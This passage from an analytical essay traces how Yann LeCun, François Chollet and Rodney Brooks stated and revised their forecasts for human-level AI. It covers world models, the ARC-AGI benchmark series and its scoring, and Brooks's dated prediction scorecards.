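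LeCun still declined to give a date in May 2022, two years after GPT-3 and six months before ChatGPT. DeepMind had just released Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, a research director there, declared that "the game is over" and that only scaling remained, meaning larger models and more data. In a reply reproduced in *Human Level AI* (2022), LeCun said that scaling is necessary but some fundamental concepts are missing. He argued that nobody knows how many, because researchers see only the most obvious ones, so "we can't predict how long it's going to take".

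### Closer until 2024, vaguer afterwards

In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, LeCun said AGI was clearly more than five years away and might take decades, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*. He expected machines as clever as a cat or dog to come first.

In October 2024, LeCun said that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade. News reports differed on what this meant. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* gives the time as "at least a decade away" near the beginning and "many years, if not a full decade" at the end. 2034 is the earliest date under the first phrase but roughly the latest under the second.

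The press also presented LeCun as an opponent of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had written that September that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and LeCun thought such talk was probably premature, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Simple Model's *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic*. But 2,000 days from that September is early 2030 and 3,000 days is late 2032, both within LeCun's decade. By the end of the year, LeCun himself was saying that human-level AI was quite possibly within a decade, and that his view was not very different from those of Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

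In December 2025 LeCun said that, in the most optimistic case, machines might have near-human intelligence, or perhaps a dog's, in five to ten years. Otherwise, he said, it would take 20 years or more. He was even more guarded in April 2026, in a talk covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that within five years researchers might, "at the very best", be convinced that they were on a good path, but would not yet have reached human intelligence. He added that for 70 years AI had been harder than people thought, and that it almost certainly still was.

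| Stated | What LeCun said | Arrival date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Decades away | Late 2030s or later |
| 2018 | AGI might take 50 years, or 100 | About 2068 or 2118 |
| August 2019 | Perhaps 50 mountains behind the first | None |
| May 2022 | Nobody can predict how long it will take | None |
| December 2023 | Clearly not in the next five years, perhaps decades | 2029 or later |
| October 2024 | Years, if not a decade | Up to about 2034 |
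| Late 2024 | Quite possibly within a decade | Possibly by 2034 |
| December 2025 | At best, near-human or perhaps dog-level in five to ten years; otherwise 20 years or more | 2030 to 2035 at best, otherwise 2045 or later |
| April 2026 | At the very best, convinced of a good path within five years, but not there yet | After April 2031 |

The passage of time explains some of the later changes. In December 2023 LeCun ruled out AGI within five years, or before the end of 2028. In April 2026 he again ruled it out within five years, or before April 2031. His earliest date moved later by two years and four months, the same amount of time that had passed between the two statements. Someone who gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year would also move the date this way without having changed their mind.

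Similarly, the latest date in LeCun's optimistic case moved only from 2034 to 2035 between late 2024 and December 2025. But the later forecast was for "near-human, or perhaps a dog", which is an easier target than human-level AI, and he added a case of 20 years or more. His earlier wording, "quite possibly within a decade", already allowed for a longer wait, so he may have held the same wide range of dates throughout, mentioning its near end at first and both ends later.

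The passage of time doesn't explain the earlier move, from 2068 or 2118 to possibly 2034, because it makes forecasts later. His expectations for the first breakthrough hardly changed. In 2018 he expected it around 2028. In February 2025 he thought another AI revolution "very likely" in three to five years, or 2028 to 2030 (Taipei Times, 2025). These are not quite the same event, but in both cases he was describing the advance that would overcome the limits of current systems.

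The time he expected AI to need after that shrank from at least 40 years in 2018 to possibly as little as five to seven in late 2024. He had called this stretch "unexplored territory", and one plausible reason for the shorter estimate is that he now had a plan for it. By May 2022, according to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, he was listing the things machines still had to learn, such as predicting the effects of their actions and splitting a complex task into smaller ones. A researcher with such a list can estimate how long each item will take, but the overall estimate depends on the list being complete, and in the same month LeCun said that nobody knew how many concepts were missing.

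### The condition: world models

LeCun's dates depend on the success of what he calls world models. A world model takes the present state of the world and an action someone is considering, and predicts the state that would follow:

next state = *f*(current state, action)

A machine with a good *f* can plan by generating a sequence of actions, predicting the result of each in turn, and adjusting the sequence until the predicted outcome matches the goal. People do this when they work out how to get an unfamiliar sofa through a doorway. LeCun argues that an agent that can't predict the consequences of its actions will act badly and perhaps dangerously.

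The difficulty is learning *f* from real data. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains why the method behind LLMs does not work for video. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't show what is about to come into view, so a model that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average.

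His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a scene into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable details. A second network predicts the next description instead of the next picture. If someone drops a bottle of water, the system should predict that the bottle will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each droplet will land. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Because the two networks learn together, training has to prevent a problem called collapse, in which the encoder ignores the scene and always gives the same description, making the second network's predictions correct but useless.

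LeCun also compares the amount of data in text and vision. All the text on the internet comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, and a four-year-old has taken in about as much through sight alone. Text is therefore not the only large source of data, but the comparison doesn't show that video teaches more, because bytes measure volume and much of what a child sees is repetition. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks it contains a lot of information about how the world works.

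So far the evidence that world models will lead to human-level AI is modest. LeCun said at a Paris conference in summer 2026 that his company's video models can already detect physically impossible events on screen, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Babies learn to do this in their first year, and noticing that an object has floated upwards is much simpler than planning a day's housework.

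### "Never" for LLMs, "within a decade" for AI

LeCun's best-known statements are about LLMs and contain no date for human-level AI. In a 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he ruled out reaching human-level AI through larger LLMs alone: "This is just not going to happen." *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he said at Davos in January 2026 that training on text alone would "never" achieve it.

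These remarks are compatible with "quite possibly within a decade" because that date covers any method, not just LLMs. If LLMs alone can't reach human level, human-level AI by 2034 would have to come from other approaches, and someone hopeful about those can still give an early date. Better LLMs therefore give LeCun little reason to bring his date forward. He would do that if world models improved, or if he came to doubt that LLMs alone will "never" reach human level.

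Secondhand summaries of expert opinion have nevertheless listed LeCun's forecast as "50+ years". His closest statement to that is a 2018 remark to Ford, which was six years old by the time he said "within a decade". A reader could also arrive at a similar figure by hearing that LLMs will never reach human level and assuming that the field has no other way to get there.

What would disprove LeCun's "never" depends on what counts as an LLM. He told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He regards this method as a primitive form of the search that intelligence needs. Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, went further at a November 2025 panel with LeCun. "They're not language models anymore", Bengio said, according to the transcript published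 by The Singju Post, because developers have turned them into agents that act step by step. If a descendant of today's reasoning models reached human level, LeCun could say it was no longer an LLM, and critics could answer that it had developed from the approach he dismissed.

One of LeCun's predictions does have a deadline, but it is ambiguous in the same way. According to The Financial News (2025), he said in Seoul on 27 October 2025 that LLMs "will become obsolete within five years", or by October 2030. He expected world models to replace them as the dominant technology. But if developers add a world model to an LLM and sell the combination, LeCun and the defenders of LLMs could both claim they were right.

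### Cats, dogs and the word "general"

LeCun used the term AGI without objection in 2018. By August 2020 he was "not a fan of the term", as The Next Web (2020) put it, and had argued that AGI does not exist because human intelligence is "nowhere near general". He held this view well before ChatGPT, so it cannot have been a reaction to the success of LLMs.

LeCun's explanation to Manyika is that evolution gave people the abilities they needed to survive and few others. A $30 gadget can beat most people at chess, and people once made careers of calculating logarithm tables that a computer now produces instantly. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which he takes to imply that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

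The objection has little effect on his dates. LeCun says that people really use AGI to mean human-level AI, which he describes as having all the capabilities of humans and perhaps exceeding them in some domains. He has no doubt that machines will get there eventually. But those capabilities include dealing with the physical world, and he points out that there are no household robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI only has to do most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition years before it met LeCun's, so when he said his estimate was close to Altman's, the two may have been predicting different achievements for the same year.

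He also introduced the term advanced machine intelligence (AMI) for the kind of intelligence found in both animals and people. AMI doesn't have to be human-level, so a machine as clever as a cat would qualify. Cats and dogs have been LeCun's usual milestones since at least 2023. In May 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI warned about controlling machines much smarter than people, he replied that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. Two years later, in Paris, he said that machines still could not do what a cat does.

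This makes his optimistic case from December 2025 hard to judge, because either a dog-level or a near-human machine in 2035 would satisfy it. LeCun may see a smaller gap between the two than most people do. He told Ford that orangutans are "almost as smart as we are" and that language is a by-product of intelligence. On that view, common sense about the physical world is most of the problem, and a machine with a dog's share of it would already be a long way toward human-level intelligence.

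In October 2026, LeCun said in Seoul that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the South Korean news site iNews24. He also expected AI to advance gradually in many fields, with no sudden arrival of a superhuman machine.

The exception fits what he had told Manyika about training. A computer can run a program or check a proof, so a model can learn from its own attempts, while in most fields a person has to judge the answers. But the exception is a large one, because OpenAI had released its big collection of new mathematical results earlier that month and programmers were using AI agents to build whole applications. A critic who believes that AI repeats what it has read has to explain how it could discover new mathematics. LeCun's explanation,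 that a computer can check the answers, works only if researchers fail to find ways of checking answers in other fields. He attached no new date to the exception.

### Did LeCun call any of this an update?

LeCun has admitted that progress surprised him, but not that it changed his dates. He told Manyika that he had not expected "a simple form of temporal prediction" to work so well for text. He had long promoted self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, and had spent at least ten years applying it to video, believing that "if we can do video, we can do everything". The method then succeeded with text, which did not particularly interest him, and video proved much harder.

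That surprise could have moved his date earlier, because success with text showed that the general method worked, or later, because difficulty with video meant that the part he considered essential was further off than he had hoped. He drew neither conclusion in the interview. He did say that AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", which sounds more definite than his 2022 position that nobody knew how many concepts were missing, but he didn't mention the difference.

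LeCun can be open about changing his mind on other matters. At the November 2025 panel, he recalled that Hinton told him in the late 1980s that progress would need unsupervised learning, which finds structure in data without labelled answers. LeCun dismissed the idea, but in the mid-2000s he, Hinton and Bengio pursued it together. Hinton and Bengio have both since moved their predicted dates for human-level AI earlier. LeCun also made a large change, from saying it might take 50 or 100 years to saying it might take ten, but he did not present this as a correction, so it counts as an unacknowledged shift.

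Gary Marcus made a related accusation in September 2022. In a 2018 paper, Marcus had argued that deep learning needed other techniques to reach AGI, and LeCun called the paper "mostly wrong". After LeCun told an interviewer in 2022 that current models were "missing essential pieces", Marcus (2022) compared seven of LeCun's statements with his own earlier ones in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* and objected that they were nearly the same.

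The conversation with Ford counts against part of this charge, because LeCun was already saying in 2018 that AI would make no significant progress until machines learned how the world works. He had debated Marcus earlier on the day of the conversation, and he told Ford that everyone agreed networks needed some built-in structure but disagreed about how much. The missing pieces he listed in 2022 also had to be compatible with gradient-based learning, the standard way of training neural networks, whereas Marcus wanted to add explicit rules. LeCun became much harsher about the limits of current systems, but he had said that something was missing before Marcus accused him of borrowing the idea.

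### A billion dollars on the answer

LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised over $1 billion in early 2026 to build world models. He therefore has a financial interest in persuading people that LLMs are a dead end and that world models will work, which could influence the dates he predicts.

But he made world models central to his account of intelligence in 2018 and 2019, long before he had a company to promote. He kept criticising LLMs while Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres to build them. He said this made him unpopular there, and he gave Meta's decision to concentrate on LLMs as one of his reasons for leaving. This suggests he is sincere, though a scientist can be attached to a research programme for reasons other than money, and a sincere, long-held view can still be wrong.

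LeCun also became more cautious about dates after he founded a company, though one would expect a founder to talk up his product. He was most optimistic in late 2024, when he worked for Meta. After he left, he added the possibility that human-level AI would take 20 years or more, and then said that even in the best case it would not arrive within five years. This caution probably does little harm to his company, AMI Labs, because he says the near-term uses of world models are in running factories, engines and other complex systems. Customers for those uses won't need human-level AI, and investors could profit long before anyone knows whether his dates were right.

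## Why did François Chollet halve his estimate?

In an August 2025 interview, François Chollet said his estimate of the time until AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five. Marcus and LeCun never announced such a change. In June 2024, Chollet had also explained what evidence would change his mind about LLMs, so readers can check whether that evidence appeared.

### Puzzles that memory can't solve

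Chollet was an engineer at Google, best known for the programming tool Keras, when he published *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. The paper is about how to measure intelligence, and it offers no date for AGI. Its main complaint is that researchers were measuring skill. A chess program can beat every human player and do nothing else, because all its ability comes from built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and averages, his formula is roughly

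intelligence = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is high when a task differs greatly from anything the system has met before. If two programs learn a new game equally well, but one needs ten practice rounds and the other needs ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Extra training data can raise a system's skill, but it also raises the denominator.

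The paper came with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old solutions doesn't help much. Solving the puzzles requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which small children already have. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest based on the puzzles. Chollet has said that average people scored about 85%.

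### "It is everything"

LLMs did badly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, though the models had improved enormously at most other things. In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, offered a $1 million prize for a solution. On 11 June, in the podcast episode *Francois Chollet*, Dwarkesh Patel asked why the following year's largest LLM would not solve the puzzles.

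Chollet replied that an LLM is a huge memory of patterns, including many small program templates for solving familiar kinds of problem. If someone asks it how many pupils in a class of 30 are left after a fifth, a third and a tenth have gone, it can retrieve the right template and fill in the numbers. An unfamiliar puzzle has no template, so the solver has to put together a new program on the spot. In Chollet's view, training a model on more templates makes it more useful but not more intelligent. Training also could never cover everything, because the world keeps changing. He said that many insects live well on fixed behaviour, and that people evolved intelligence because fixed behaviour was not enough for them.

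Patel had a good counterexample. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a dictionary and grammar book for a language that has fewer than 200 living speakers and was not in the model's training data. The model could then translate into it. The example shows how hard it is to distinguish memory from adaptation, though one could answer that translation is a familiar skill even when the language is new.

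The exchange that matters most for Chollet's later update was about how hard it would be to build models that can adapt while working on a problem. Patel said many people who believed in scaling agreed that models needed this ability, but expected developers to add it without much trouble. Chollet disagreed, saying "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything."

He was also "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would score 80% on ARC within a year, but said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model met something truly new and adapted to it on the fly. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, an essay about the interview, records Chollet's opinion that existing methods had reached a plateau. Knoop added that the longer ARC went unsolved, the more plausible the plateau would look, which implies that an early solution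 would count against it.

Chollet estimated at this time that AGI was about ten years away, which was fairly soon for someone who thought the industry was taking the wrong approach. He blamed OpenAI for part of the wait, saying that it had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into LLMs. The two figures imply that AGI could otherwise have arrived between about 2024 and 2029. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark for TechRadar in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet had brought his forecast forward twice by then, so the quotation is a poor guide to the dates he gives now.

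### o3 and test-time adaptation

OpenAI announced o3's results on 20 December 2024, six months after the interview. The model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the contest's $10,000 limit on computing, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The second score was above the 80% that Chollet had doubted and close to his figure for average people. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

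Chollet was impressed by test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its approach while solving a problem. Most LLMs before o1 did not do this. Their developers froze them after training, so they handled an unfamiliar puzzle the same way as a familiar one.

Jack Cole, who held the best ARC score in June 2024, used extra training, one of several ways to make a model adapt. For each puzzle, his system copied a small LLM, trained the copy on that puzzle and used it to produce the answer. The method scored 35%, but according to Chollet, it would have scored 1% or 2% without the extra training.

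o3 adapts without altering its network. It writes out a long series of steps in which it can propose a rule, compare it with the example grids, drop it and try another. In the expensive run, it made more than a thousand attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 43 million words on each one. Chollet's guess at the time was that o3 searches through possible programs written in ordinary language, though OpenAI had not said how it works.

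One reason to discount the result was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles. Chollet had warned in June that a high score would mean less if it came from practice on similar problems. Another reason was the amount of computing o3 used, a serious weakness under a definition based on efficiency. If the cost rose in proportion to computing, the larger run could have cost up to $1.7 million.

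Chollet knew all this and still accepted that o3 had done something new. But on 6 January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He said that passing it showed a system had some fluid intelligence, but showed "rather little" about how close the system was to a person.

Results on a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, supported this caution. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that o3 scored only 3%, while at least two members of the public with no training solved each puzzle. Between two and ten people tried each one, so the claim that people can solve 100% of the puzzles describes the group, and an average person would score less.

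Critics accused Chollet of moving the goalposts. In 2019 he had presented the original puzzles as a measure of "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", a much larger claim than the one he made after o3 solved them. But before anyone had solved them, he told Patel that a five-year-old could get more than half right and that the test might have flaws. His definition of AGI also stayed the same. ARC Prize, the foundation he set up with Knoop, still defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

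### Four years, or five?

The fall from ten years to five looks like a shift of five years. But the two figures start from different dates. Chollet's ten-year estimate belongs to 2024:

2024 + 10 = about 2034

August 2025 + 5 = about August 2030

Chollet's predicted arrival date therefore moved by roughly four years, or between about three and a half and four and a half, depending on the month in 2024 when he made the earlier statement.

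Still, if Chollet gave AGI the same chance of arriving each year, the passage of time alone would have left his estimated wait at ten years. The five-year cut would then be a fair measure of how much the evidence affected him. It would mean he doubled the yearly chance, from about 7% to about 14%.

Chollet halved his estimate even though o3 had just failed ARC-AGI-2. One plausible explanation is that his ten years included time for someone to find a method that could adapt to new problems at all, and nobody knew how long that would take. Once the method existed, the remaining work was to improve it, which a field with money and a measurable target can often do quickly.

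In March 2026 Chollet predicted AGI between 2030 and the early 2030s, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. This is about the same date he gave in August 2025, with some room for delay. The version numbers make the forecast easier to check. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, so at one version a year the sixth would appear in 2029 and the seventh in 2030. ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Chollet was therefore in effect predicting when he and his colleagues would run out of puzzles that people can learn to solve more efficiently than machines. If they can still easily invent such puzzles for an eighth version, his forecast will have been too optimistic.

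| Stated | What Chollet said | Arrival date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About ten years | About 2034 |
| August 2025 | About five years, down from ten | About 2030 |
| March 2026 | 2030 to the early 2030s, around ARC-AGI-6 or 7 | 2030 to about 2033 |
| September 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as expected, so the forecast moves earlier | Earlier than the March range, no year given |

### ARC-AGI-3 and a second update

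ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. When the test came out, the best models scored under 1%. A few weeks later, the blogger ddxgz reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Around June, ARC Prize announced a record of 1.5% for Opus 4.8 in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and scores rose steeply after that.

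| When | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| By September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Every level cleared |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

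The November figures come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The first also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. A year and a half earlier, o3 had scored 3%.

The scoring rule exaggerates both the early failures and the later rise. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that the score depends on the square of a model's efficiency, so a model that takes 100 steps where a person takes 10 gets 1%:

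score = (human steps / model steps)²

A model that finished every level in fifteen times as many steps as a person would score about 0.4%, close to GPT-5.5's result. By the same formula, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would mean about 3.6 times as many steps as a person, and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% about 1.3 times. An eightfold rise in the score therefore requires less than a threefold rise in efficiency. These calculations assume that the models finished every level, which the weaker ones surely did not. One critic told Chollet that the rule was designed to produce low scores.

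The two columns of the table differ in the harness, the software around a model that determines its tools and memory. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness adapted for OpenAI's models keeps their full reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations. It raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $19,000. Memory seems to account for most of the difference, since GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

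Chollet had argued in the spring that a good score with elaborate scaffolding reflects the intelligence of the people who built the scaffolding, and that a true AGI would need no human in the loop. That objection is strong against software that contains hints about the games, but weaker against OpenAI's adapter, which mainly lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only brief notes would also play badly.

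GPT-6 Astra's results led to his second update. Chollet said in September that progress was "twice as fast" as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese report. The report does not say which year he now predicts. The comparison probably refers to his February prediction that models would max out ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, which intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, recalled after the launch. GPT-6 Astra did so in about six months, if one accepts the adapted score. His March range for AGI must already have allowed for fast progress on the test, so he had reason to revise it because of the speed, not the high score alone.

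Halving the wait Chollet gave in March would put AGI in about 2028 or 2029, but he hasn't given those years himself. Progress on one test also may not carry over to everything else. OpenAI announced an "AGI era" when it launched GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize did not agree that the model was AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

### Did Chollet concede the argument about LLMs?

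Some readers thought the shorter estimate vindicated scaling. Others thought Chollet had conceded nothing to scaling, because they believed his date depended on program synthesis, much as LeCun's dates depend on world models.

Program synthesis is an automatic search for a program that solves a given task. For an ARC puzzle, the computer combines simple operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, until it finds a sequence that turns every example input into the right output. The number of possible combinations makes this difficult. With 50 operations to choose from, there are about 312 million programs five steps long. If a neural network could narrow each step to the five most likely operations, only 3,125 would be left. Chollet has long favoured combining neural networks with program search in this way, and in early 2025 he and Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to build such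 a system.

Some independent evidence supports the idea. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a search program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combination scored 31.53%, higher than either scored alone. But descendants of LLMs have since scored three times as much on the same series of puzzles, so a high score evidently doesn't require a separate search program, though using one may be much cheaper.

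Chollet's revisions are also evidence that his date does not depend on program synthesis alone. He brought it forward after OpenAI's o3 and again after its GPT-6 Astra, though he had accused the company of delaying AGI. If the date depended only on program synthesis, these models should have made no difference to it, so he must regard them as progress toward AGI.

Chollet can say so without contradicting himself because he thinks reasoning models carry out a kind of program search. ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra fits this view: the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. That looks very much like putting together new programs for new tasks, which Chollet told Patel in 2024 that LLMs could not do. Whether the result vindicates or refutes him depends on whether GPT-6 Astra is an LLM, and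 the same question makes LeCun's "never" difficult to test.

In a June 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet said that bigger models would not be enough and that models needed to adapt at test time. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 support him. They rose five points over four years of larger LLMs, and more than seventy in a few months with test-time adaptation. The believers in scaling, as Patel described them, agreed that adaptation was necessary but thought developers could add it to an LLM fairly easily. They were right about that, since OpenAI released o1 three months after the interview. Chollet had overestimated how hard adaptation would be to add, and a predicted date for AGI depends on that difficulty.

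Chollet's criticism that AI models learn inefficiently has held up better. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, but those counts leave out everything the model learned in training, which his 2019 formula includes as experience. The human testers had a few decades of ordinary life to draw on, while GPT-6 Astra had trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of years. A model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still learn far less efficiently than a person by Chollet's original definition.

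## Has Rodney Brooks moved any of his dates?

Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions in 2018 and has graded them every January since, without changing those dates. A year before GPT-3 came out, he moved his date for AGI from 2200 to 2300, the only date he has clearly changed.

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, directed MIT's AI laboratory for a decade, and now works on warehouse robots at Robust.AI. He judges a technology by whether paying customers can rely on it. In 2018 he told Martin Ford that it takes about 30 years to get from the first laboratory demonstration to a practical product, and gave self-driving cars as an example.

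### The 2018 tables

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) argued that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread once someone has shown that it works. He marked each of his predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel as "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime". He defined his lifetime as ending in 2050, just after his 95th birthday, and promised to review the list every New Year's Day until then.

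The tables have no entry for AGI, but several entries describe steps toward it.

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | Date | His verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
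| An AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot with a real idea of its own existence, or that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not in his lifetime | Open |

The mouse entry makes more sense given what Brooks told Ford. He complained that no AI program knew today was a different day from yesterday, except as a number on a calendar. He said programs had no memory of their experiences and no long-term goals, and he called each one "an idiot savant living in a sea of now."

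Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he had never changed his original predictions. But *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) lists a limited driverless taxi service in a major US city as no earlier than 2022, while his tables from 2023 onwards give 2021. This looks like a copying error, and he counts the prediction as correct either way.

### From 2200 to 2300

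When Ford asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AGI, Brooks answered 2200, "but it's just a guess". In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019), Brooks wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the year he had been using in recent talks. He thus acknowledged moving his date 100 years later, a very large change for so short a time.

The essay argues that AGI can't arrive before self-driving cars, because an AI with human-level abilities should be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years, or from 2049 to 2069. Brooks thought AGI was much harder than driving.

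A reader objected in the comments that Urmson expected small driverless services within five years and meant that the cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread. Brooks replied that Urmson was talking about cars that can drive anywhere. If the reader was right, the 30 to 50 years is an estimate of how long people will take to replace their cars, and AGI could exist long before they finish. Brooks (2026) himself warns against this kind of confusion in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, where he blames many bad predictions on people who confuse the speed of research with the speed of hype, deployment or economic change. Even if Brooks read Urmson correctly, the argument only rules out AGI before the middle of this century and gives no reason to prefer 2300 to 2200.

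In about 2020, Brooks gave a more general reason for expecting a long wait. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compared deep learning to the engine that made aeroplanes possible, and human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Aeroplanes changed the world, but a hundred years of better aeroplanes would not have reached the Moon, because that took rockets. He sees better LLMs as better aeroplanes, so they don't bring his date forward. He admitted that he had started with the belief and then looked for an analogy, so the comparison explains his view but doesn't support it.

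Brooks also wrote that his predicted wait in surveys is usually ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person's. The gap was smaller in Ford's poll. The 18 answers averaged 2099, so his wait was about two and a half times the average of the other 17.

The extra century makes little difference to the chance of AGI in the near future. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, a median of 2200 gives it about an 11% chance of arriving before 2050, and a median of 2300 gives it about 7%. Brooks has never published probabilities like these, and his tables suggest that he would give lower ones.

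### What he wrote as LLMs improved

In January 2021 Brooks called GPT-3 an overhyped stupidity. He repeated someone else's comparison of it to a ouija board, in which people see what they want to see, and predicted that GPT-3's rambling would keep it out of "any serious product". Less than two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a popular product built on a successor to GPT-3.

A month after ChatGPT's release, Brooks advised, "Calm down people." In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) said that LLMs "may find a niche" but were not a foundation for general intelligence, and he expected the novelty to wear off when companies tried to build on them. He also said that overall progress would be even slower than he had thought in 2018. This was another acknowledged update toward later dates, but it covered cars and rockets as well as AI, and he gave no new dates. Hiltzik (2024),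 in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, quotes him warning in January 2024 that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner." Two years later, Brooks wrote that popular hype about AI was at its peak.

Brooks stayed calm because he considered an impressive demonstration weak evidence of general ability. When a person discusses an X-ray well, it is safe to assume that they can also describe the weather outside the window. People wrongly make the same inference about machines, but a program that can discuss an X-ray may be unable to do anything related. This argument is weaker for LLMs, because they already do many different things and nobody has to infer their breadth from a single one.

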